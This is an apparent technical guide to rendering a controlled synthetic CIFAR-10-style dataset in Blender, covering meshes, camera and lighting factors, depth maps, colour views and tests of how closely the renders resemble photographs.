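Vehicle meshes are easier to find than animal meshes. For *A3D*, Wang, Mu and colleagues took 48,716 meshes in 40 classes from ShapeNet, including vehicles, furniture and consumer products. The six animal classes need another source, such as the online library that MAPS used. Animals also change posture. A render of a standing cat won't match a photograph of a cat curled up on a sofa, so the researcher should look for meshes in several postures per class.

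Each mesh comes with a licence. CC0 allows any use, CC BY requires credit, and CC BY-NC forbids commercial use. One restrictive mesh can limit what others may do with the whole set, so it's simplest to record the source, creator and licence of every mesh from the start, and to leave out any mesh with unclear terms.

Many meshes also need repair. Wang and colleagues found flipped and overlapping triangles in ShapeNet that broke their renders. They rebuilt every surface with the program ManifoldPlus, which slightly altered sharp corners but left few visible traces. They then scaled all objects to fit a one-metre cube, because a wood grain of fixed size looks very different on a table one metre wide than on one a hundred metres wide.

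For the CIFAR-10 set, the researcher turns every mesh so that it stands upright and its front points along the x axis, which makes azimuths comparable. Following MAPS, the researcher then scales every mesh so that its farthest point is 0.5 units from its centre, which makes a frog and an airplane about equally long. This removes real size, which is rarely clear from a photograph of a single object.

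The training and test sets should contain different meshes, not just different views. If the same truck appears in both, a network can do well on the test by memorizing that truck. Wang and colleagues set aside 10% of the meshes in each class to prevent this. A researcher with 60 meshes per class might use 50 for training and 10 for testing. Rendering 100 images of each mesh would then match CIFAR-10's 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. Online libraries often contain recoloured copies of the same model, which should all go in the same set.

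A thousand test images of ten meshes contain less information than a thousand independent images. If a network recognises half of the meshes from every view and the others from none, the standard error of its 50% accuracy is about 16 percentage points, because there are only ten independent observations. Treating the images as independent would give 1.6 points.

### Camera, lamp and angles

With the object at the origin, a camera at azimuth a, elevation e and distance d has the position

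p = d(cos e cos a, cos e sin a, sin e)

For a = 30°, e = 20° and d = 2, the camera position p is 2 × (0.940 × 0.866, 0.940 × 0.5, 0.342) = (1.63, 0.94, 0.68). The camera looks along −p, towards the origin, and roll turns it around that line. Blender's default lens covers a width of 0.72d at distance d, so a car seen from the side spans about 22 of the 32 pixels at d = 2 and about 11 at d = 4.

A camera in Blender looks along its own negative z axis, but many other programs use a different convention. *RICO* (2023), a method for reconstructing rooms, rotated Blender's camera poses by 180° around the x axis to match ScanNet, a collection of scanned interiors. Storing the azimuth, elevation, distance and roll next to the camera matrix makes mistakes in converting between conventions easy to find.

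These are the nine factors of the example, with the form in which a probe might predict them:

| Factor | Range | Target for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Camera azimuth | 0° to 360° | cosine and sine |
| Camera elevation | −10° to 60° | degrees |
| Camera distance | 1.5 to 4 | distance |
| Camera roll | −15° to 15° | degrees |
| Lamp azimuth | 0° to 360° | cosine and sine, relative to the camera |
| Lamp elevation | 10° to 80° | degrees |
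| Lamp power | 1 to 16 | logarithm |
| Lamp colour | warm to cool | colour temperature |
| Background | 200 photographs | which photograph |

The lamp's azimuth needs care because shading in the image depends on where the lamp is relative to the camera. A lamp at 90° with a camera at 30° lights the object from the same side of the picture as a lamp at 150° with a camera at 90°, since the two are 60° apart in both cases. A network could encode that difference well and still score poorly on the lamp's azimuth in the scene.

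None of the ten classes has exact rotational symmetry, as the square in dSprites does, but at 32 × 32 pixels the bow and stern of some ships may look the same. To find such cases, the researcher can render each mesh at a and a + 180° and compare the images. If they barely differ, the cosine and sine of 2a are fairer targets, because they are the same at both angles.

Many training programs flip half the images from left to right, which makes a car at azimuth 30° look like the same car at −30°. Whenever a program flips an image, it therefore has to reverse the signs of camera azimuth, lamp azimuth and roll in the labels.

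### Which combinations to render

Nine factors with ten values each make 10⁹ images per mesh. Wang and colleagues' system rendered 200,000 images in just under a day on a small cluster, and at that rate a single mesh would take almost 14 years. The alternatives are much cheaper, but each supports fewer conclusions:

| Scheme | Images per mesh | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 1,000,000,000 | every interaction |
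| Change one factor from a default | 82 | effects near the default |
| Change up to two factors | 2,998 | interactions of pairs near the default |
| Draw all factors at random | any number | average effects over the whole range |

Random sampling works well for the training set because it leaves little correlation between factors. With N images, two independently drawn factors have a chance correlation of about 1/√N, or 0.014 for the 5,000 training images of one class. Latin hypercube sampling, which MAPS uses, covers each factor's range more evenly. To split variance among factors as Aubry and Russell do, the researcher can add a small grid that includes every combination of the chosen values. A grid of 36 camera azimuths, 12 lamp azimuths and the 100 test meshes has 43,200 images.

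Independent factors are unrealistic, however. CIFAR-10's airplanes are often in the sky and its ships are usually on water, while random draws put ships in the sky. That is what one wants for finding out whether a network depends on the background, but not for imitating the benchmark. A compromise is to make the correlation itself adjustable. Divide the backgrounds into ten groups, one typical of each class. With probability q, draw a background from the object's own group, and otherwise from any group. The share of typical backgrounds is then

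q + (1 − q)/10

With q = 0.8, 82% of the images have a typical background. The researcher can train networks at several values of q and test them all on images rendered with q = 0, of which 10% have a typical background. If accuracy on ships in front of forests falls as the training value of q rises, the correlation in the training images is responsible.

Correlations can also appear by accident. If the program discards scenes in which the ground hides the object, much as CLEVR's program discards crowded scenes, flat objects will be shown less often from low camera elevations. The correlations that matter are the ones in the final dataset, after these scenes have been discarded.

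### How much variety is worth having

Wang and colleagues tested how reducing one kind of variety in the training images affects a network. They trained ResNet-50s to name the object in 200,000 renders. For some networks, the renders had the full range of meshes, materials, camera angles and environments (panoramic photographs that provide both the background and the light). For the others, the range of one of these was reduced. They then tested each network on renders of new meshes with full variety, and fine-tuned it on photographs.

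The table gives accuracy with a factor fixed at a single value. The second column of numbers is the result after further training on 4,000 fully varied renders, and the third is an average over three benchmarks.

| Reduced to one value | New renders | After 4,000 varied renders | Pets, flowers and birds | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.2 | – | 79.6 | 95.5 |
| Material | 71.5 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 95.2 |
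| Mesh (one per class) | 46.9 | 74.3 | 79.0 | 95.5 |
| Camera angle | 46.8 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 95.4 |
| Environment | 20.4 | 71.6 | 76.0 | 95.0 |
| (No renders at all) | – | – | 48.2 | 95.0 |

A network trained on only one angle of each object fails on most other angles, but it is almost as useful a starting point for learning from photographs as one trained on many angles. Only removing environments has a sizable effect that remains after training on photographs. More environments seem to help up to a point. Accuracy on new renders was still 82.2% with 120 of the 480 environments, but fell to 67.4% with 60. This suggests that the 200 backgrounds in the example are enough, though the example's images are much smaller.

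Each environment also lights the object, so these results can't show whether background or lighting matters more. An environment also has no single light direction to record. The example therefore uses one lamp and adds the background photograph afterwards. Blender can render the object on a transparent background and save its shadow separately, so that the shadow can be used to darken the photograph where it would fall.

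In the CIFAR-10 column, even a network that had never seen a render reached 95.0% after training on 50,000 photographs, so results from fine-tuning on all of CIFAR-10 are almost useless for judging the quality of the renders.

### What the depth map contains

Blender saves extra images, called passes, alongside the colour image. The *Passes* page of Blender's manual describes the depth pass as the distance to the nearest visible surface, which could mean either the straight-line distance from the camera or the distance along the viewing axis. *Cycles* is Blender's path tracer, a renderer that follows the paths of light through the scene. Developers changed its code so that, for an ordinary perspective camera, it now measures depth along the viewing axis, as most renderers do. Earlier versions used the straight-line distance.

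If a point appears at horizontal offset u and vertical offset v from the image centre, measured in focal lengths, the two are related by

distance = depth × √(1 + u² + v²)

With the default lens, u and v reach 0.36 at the corners. A flat wall facing the camera at a depth of 2 therefore has a distance of 2 at the center of the picture and 2.24 at the corners. *BlenderProc2* (Denninger, Winkelbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a Python tool that runs Blender and saves such labels, with separate commands for depth and distance.

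Pixels on the edges of objects need more thought. Cycles computes the colour of a pixel from many samples spread over its area, so a pixel that is 60% car and 40% wall gets a mixture of both colours. Depth comes from one sample, according to an older version of Blender's manual, so the same pixel gets the depth of either the car or the wall. Averaging the depths would be worse, because if the car is 2 units away and the wall 10, the result is 5.2, where there is no object. Edge pixels are a larger share of an object in a small image. They make up about a fifth of the pixels touched by a disc 22 pixels wide, compared with 3% for the same disc in an image eight times as wide.

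One solution is to render at 256 × 256 pixels and reduce each block of 8 × 8 pixels to one. For each block, the researcher averages the colours, takes the median depth of the object's pixels and stores the share of the block those pixels cover. BlenderProc's optional smoothing for depth maps should stay off. Motion blur and depth of field should also stay off because they make Blender's depth pass noisy.

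Pixels that show no surface also get a depth value. The Blender bug report *Disabled Render Layers output a Z-value of 0.0* puts it at roughly 10¹⁰, while one of BlenderProc's functions returns infinity. A single pixel at 10¹⁰ raises the mean depth of a 32 × 32 image to about ten million, so the researcher has to exclude the background before computing any average or R². Blender's *Normalize Node*, which people often use to make depth maps visible, rescales each image by its own minimum and maximum, so the same grey can mean different depths in different images. It's safer to save raw values in OpenEXR, a file format that stores decimal numbers at high precision.

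For masks, the object index pass gives each pixel the number of one object. The Cryptomatte pass records several objects per pixel and how much each contributes, which suits edge pixels that cover more than one object. For transparent parts, the surface recorded depends on an opacity threshold. If a car window has an opacity of 0.3, a threshold of 0 gives the depth of the glass and a threshold of 0.5 gives the depth of the seat behind it. BlenderProc can number objects automatically, but it assigns the numbers at random for each rendering call, so number 7 may be a truck in one call and a frog in the next.

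The example's geometry can be used to check the depth maps. No point of an object lies more than 0.5 from its centre, so every depth on the object must be between d − 0.5 and d + 0.5. This narrow range also means that a probe can predict depth well without any information about the object's shape. If d varies evenly from 1.5 to 4, its variance is 0.52, while the relief of the visible surface might have a variance of about 0.02. A probe that recovers only d, perhaps from the object's apparent size, would then reach an R² of about 0.96 on depth. To test whether a network encodes the object's shape in depth, the researcher should first subtract d from the depth map.

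### From lamp power to pixel value

Blender computes light on a linear scale, on which doubling the power of the only lamp doubles the value of every pixel. The saved picture doesn't keep this relation. According to Blender's *Displays and Views*, ordinary image files receive a "view", a conversion that fits the colours to a screen. With the view called Standard, which only applies the screen's own encoding, a grey surface changes like this:

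| Lamp power | Linear value | Saved value (0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 89 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 124 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 170 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 231 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 255 |

The saved value rises by a factor of 2.6 while the power rises eightfold, and the last step is cut off at white. A linear probe may therefore predict the logarithm of power better than power itself, even if the network only measures brightness.

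Another view, AgX, imitates film and makes strongly lit colours paler. The pictures look more like photographs, but a brighter lamp also makes a red car less red, which mixes two factors that the researcher set separately. If object colour is a factor, the Khronos PBR Neutral view is a better choice, because its designers wanted the saved colour to match the material's colour under neutral light.

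The researcher can postpone this decision by saving the colour images in OpenEXR as well, since these files stay linear according to Blender's *Color Spaces*. Linear files also reduce rendering time. Cycles can store each lamp's contribution as a separate image, and because light adds up, doubling its pixel values gives the same result as rendering again with twice the power. One render per pose and lamp direction is therefore enough for every power and colour in the table of factors.

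### Exact depth and estimated depth

Researchers have to estimate depth when their pictures don't come from a 3D scene. In a 2023 study that moved objects in Stable Diffusion's pictures, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images and estimated their depth with a network called MiDaS. MiDaS gives relative inverse depth, which is proportional to 1/depth with an unknown scale. Surfaces at 2, 4 and 8 metres might therefore get the same values (0.5, 0.25 and 0.125) as surfaces at 20, 40 and 80 metres.

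A probe that predicts these labels agrees with MiDaS, including where MiDaS is wrong. If the probed network and MiDaS both treat a dark patch as a hole, the probe's score goes up. Chen and colleagues also removed offensive and distorted pictures, pictures without depth, and pictures in which a second network, TRACER, found no main object. This selection adds to the problem, because the 617 remaining pictures are presumably easier for both labelling networks than a random sample would be.

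Their main result holds despite these objections. The typical error in depth was 0.47 for the trained network and 0.95 for one with random weights, and errors shared with MiDaS are unlikely to explain such a large gap. But estimated labels would be a poor basis for finer questions, such as whether a network places a car's mirror in front of its door. A renderer provides the exact depths needed for those questions without extra labeling work.

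### Adding realism with a diffusion model

Renders of CIFAR-10's animals will probably look artificial, but a diffusion model can make them look more like photographs. Repasky, Dick and Abbasnejad did this for people in *BLURD*. They rendered heads and shoulders in Cycles with recorded factors such as hair colour, age and camera angle. They then used Stable Diffusion to generate a new image from each render, its depth map, a map of surface directions, a coarse map of its colours and a caption describing the recorded factors.

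People rated the realism of the images from 1 to 5. The renders scored 2.42, the repainted images 3.98 and real portraits 4.70. Networks trained on the repainted images to outline parts of the face also did better on real portraits than networks trained on the renders, whether or not the training images were cropped, flipped and recoloured.

The drawback is that the labels now describe what Stable Diffusion was supposed to paint, which may differ from what it painted. When it had only a caption to guide it, the colours of shirt, hair and background ran into one another. These images scored 4.19 for realism, higher than the fully guided ones, so realism and control conflict somewhat. Simple meshes made this conflict worse because their flat facets showed up in the repainted pictures. Reducing the influence of the depth map hid the facets but let the factors drift from their labelled values.

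Repasky and colleagues maintain that their full method keeps the same control as the renders. Their main evidence is that CLIP networks identify almost all the factors more accurately in the repainted images. I find this less convincing because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to process captions, which may partly explain why its images are easy for CLIP. They also found that changing one factor moved CLIP's features in a much less consistent direction in the repainted images than in the renders. They attribute this to the regularity of 3D rendering, but it may also mean that changing one factor, such as hair colour, changed other things in the repainted image.

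For the CIFAR-10 set, repainting the renders with a diffusion model is better as a check than as the main source of images. Repainting would probably preserve a horse's outline, and so its pose label, but the depth map and surface directions contain no information about the lamp, so the lighting labels may no longer match the image. Much of the added detail would also disappear when the picture shrinks to 32 × 32 pixels. If a result on the renders also holds on a repainted copy of the test set, the renders' artificial look is unlikely to have caused it.

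### Fixed images, rendering on demand and differentiable rendering

The 60,000 colour images in the finished set take up only 184 megabytes uncompressed, and the depth maps another 246, so anyone can download them and test networks on exactly the same pictures. But researchers can't use a fixed set to answer questions about values that nobody rendered.

Rendering on demand removes that limit, as in MAPS. *BlendTorch* (2020) describes a library that renders in Blender in real time, so that training can influence which images come next. Faster rendering is usually less realistic. Denninger and colleagues contrast game engines, which produce dozens of images per second that look right to people, with path tracers, which are slower but follow the physics of light. Repeating an experiment requires the same software. Blender's *Change Log* lists commands removed or renamed between versions 5.1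 and 5.2, and the meaning of the depth pass has changed in the past. Researchers should therefore publish the Blender version, the random seeds and the script along with the meshes.

A third kind of renderer can also compute how each pixel would change if a vertex or a material changed slightly. This makes it possible to search for scenes by gradient descent instead of sampling them. Beilharz and Wallis (2025), in *MRD*, use such a renderer, Mitsuba 3, to look for objects that differ physically but give a network the same features:

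1. Render a target object, such as a dragon, from several directions and record the network's features.
2. Start from a different object, such as a sphere with 16,000 vertices, and render it from the same directions.
3. Compute how moving each vertex would bring the features closer to the target's.
4. Move the vertices a little in that direction and repeat, up to 500 times.

The outcome counted as a match if its features were at least as similar to the target's as those of an object reconstructed directly from the target's pixels. For materials, 20 of the 24 combinations of material and network were matches, compared with only 15 of 71 for shapes. In the most striking case, which narrowly missed the criterion, a ResNet-50 gave a spiky blob almost the same features as a dragon, although no person would confuse the two.

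A random sample of poses and lamps would never have included that blob, so the search can reveal insensitivity that an ordinary dataset misses. The result is less surprising if the network's features are similar for any two objects. Beilharz and Wallis illustrate how to check this for LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity, with 1,000 unrelated meshes, which scored clearly lower. The ResNet would need the same comparison. The search also required a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory for shapes and 48 for materials, and random sampling is enough for most questions about pose and light.

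### Do the renders resemble CIFAR-10?

A good first test is to take a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's photographs and run it on renders from ordinary views. Suppose it gets 95% of the photographs right and 70% of the renders. The researcher should then check its accuracy on each mesh. If it gets a few meshes wrong from every side, they are probably badly modeled, and the researcher can remove them as long as that decision doesn't depend on the unusual views that the study is about. The researcher should compare accuracy on those unusual views with the 70% on ordinary renders, not the 95% on photographs.

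The reverse test is to train a network only on the renders and test it on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs. This test is much more sensitive to poor renders than the fine-tuning in A3D, because the network can't compensate for them by learning from photographs.

A third network can learn to tell renders from photographs of the same class. An accuracy of 50% would mean that it found no difference, but it will probably find one easily, so the important thing is to identify which difference it uses. If average brightness and contrast are enough to tell them apart, adjusting the lamp may fix the problem. If the network still succeeds on images reduced to outlines, the problem is in the meshes or the choice of views.

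All these tests compare whole collections of images, which differ in pose, light and background as well as in rendering. Matching each photograph with a render of the same scene separates the effect of rendering from the others. *Beyond Photo Realism for Domain Adaptation from Synthetic Data* (2019) made such pairs by rebuilding the toys of NORB in simulation, using the position, rotation, camera and lighting that NORB records for every photograph. CIFAR-10 has no such records, so the researcher would have to estimate these values by eye, perhaps for 20 photographs per class, and render a similar object in the same pose. If the classifier fails on both the photograph and the render of a truck from behind, but gets both right from the side, the effect of azimuth is likely to be real. If it fails only on the renders from behind, the meshes may lack the tail lights and number plates that it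 relies on in photographs.
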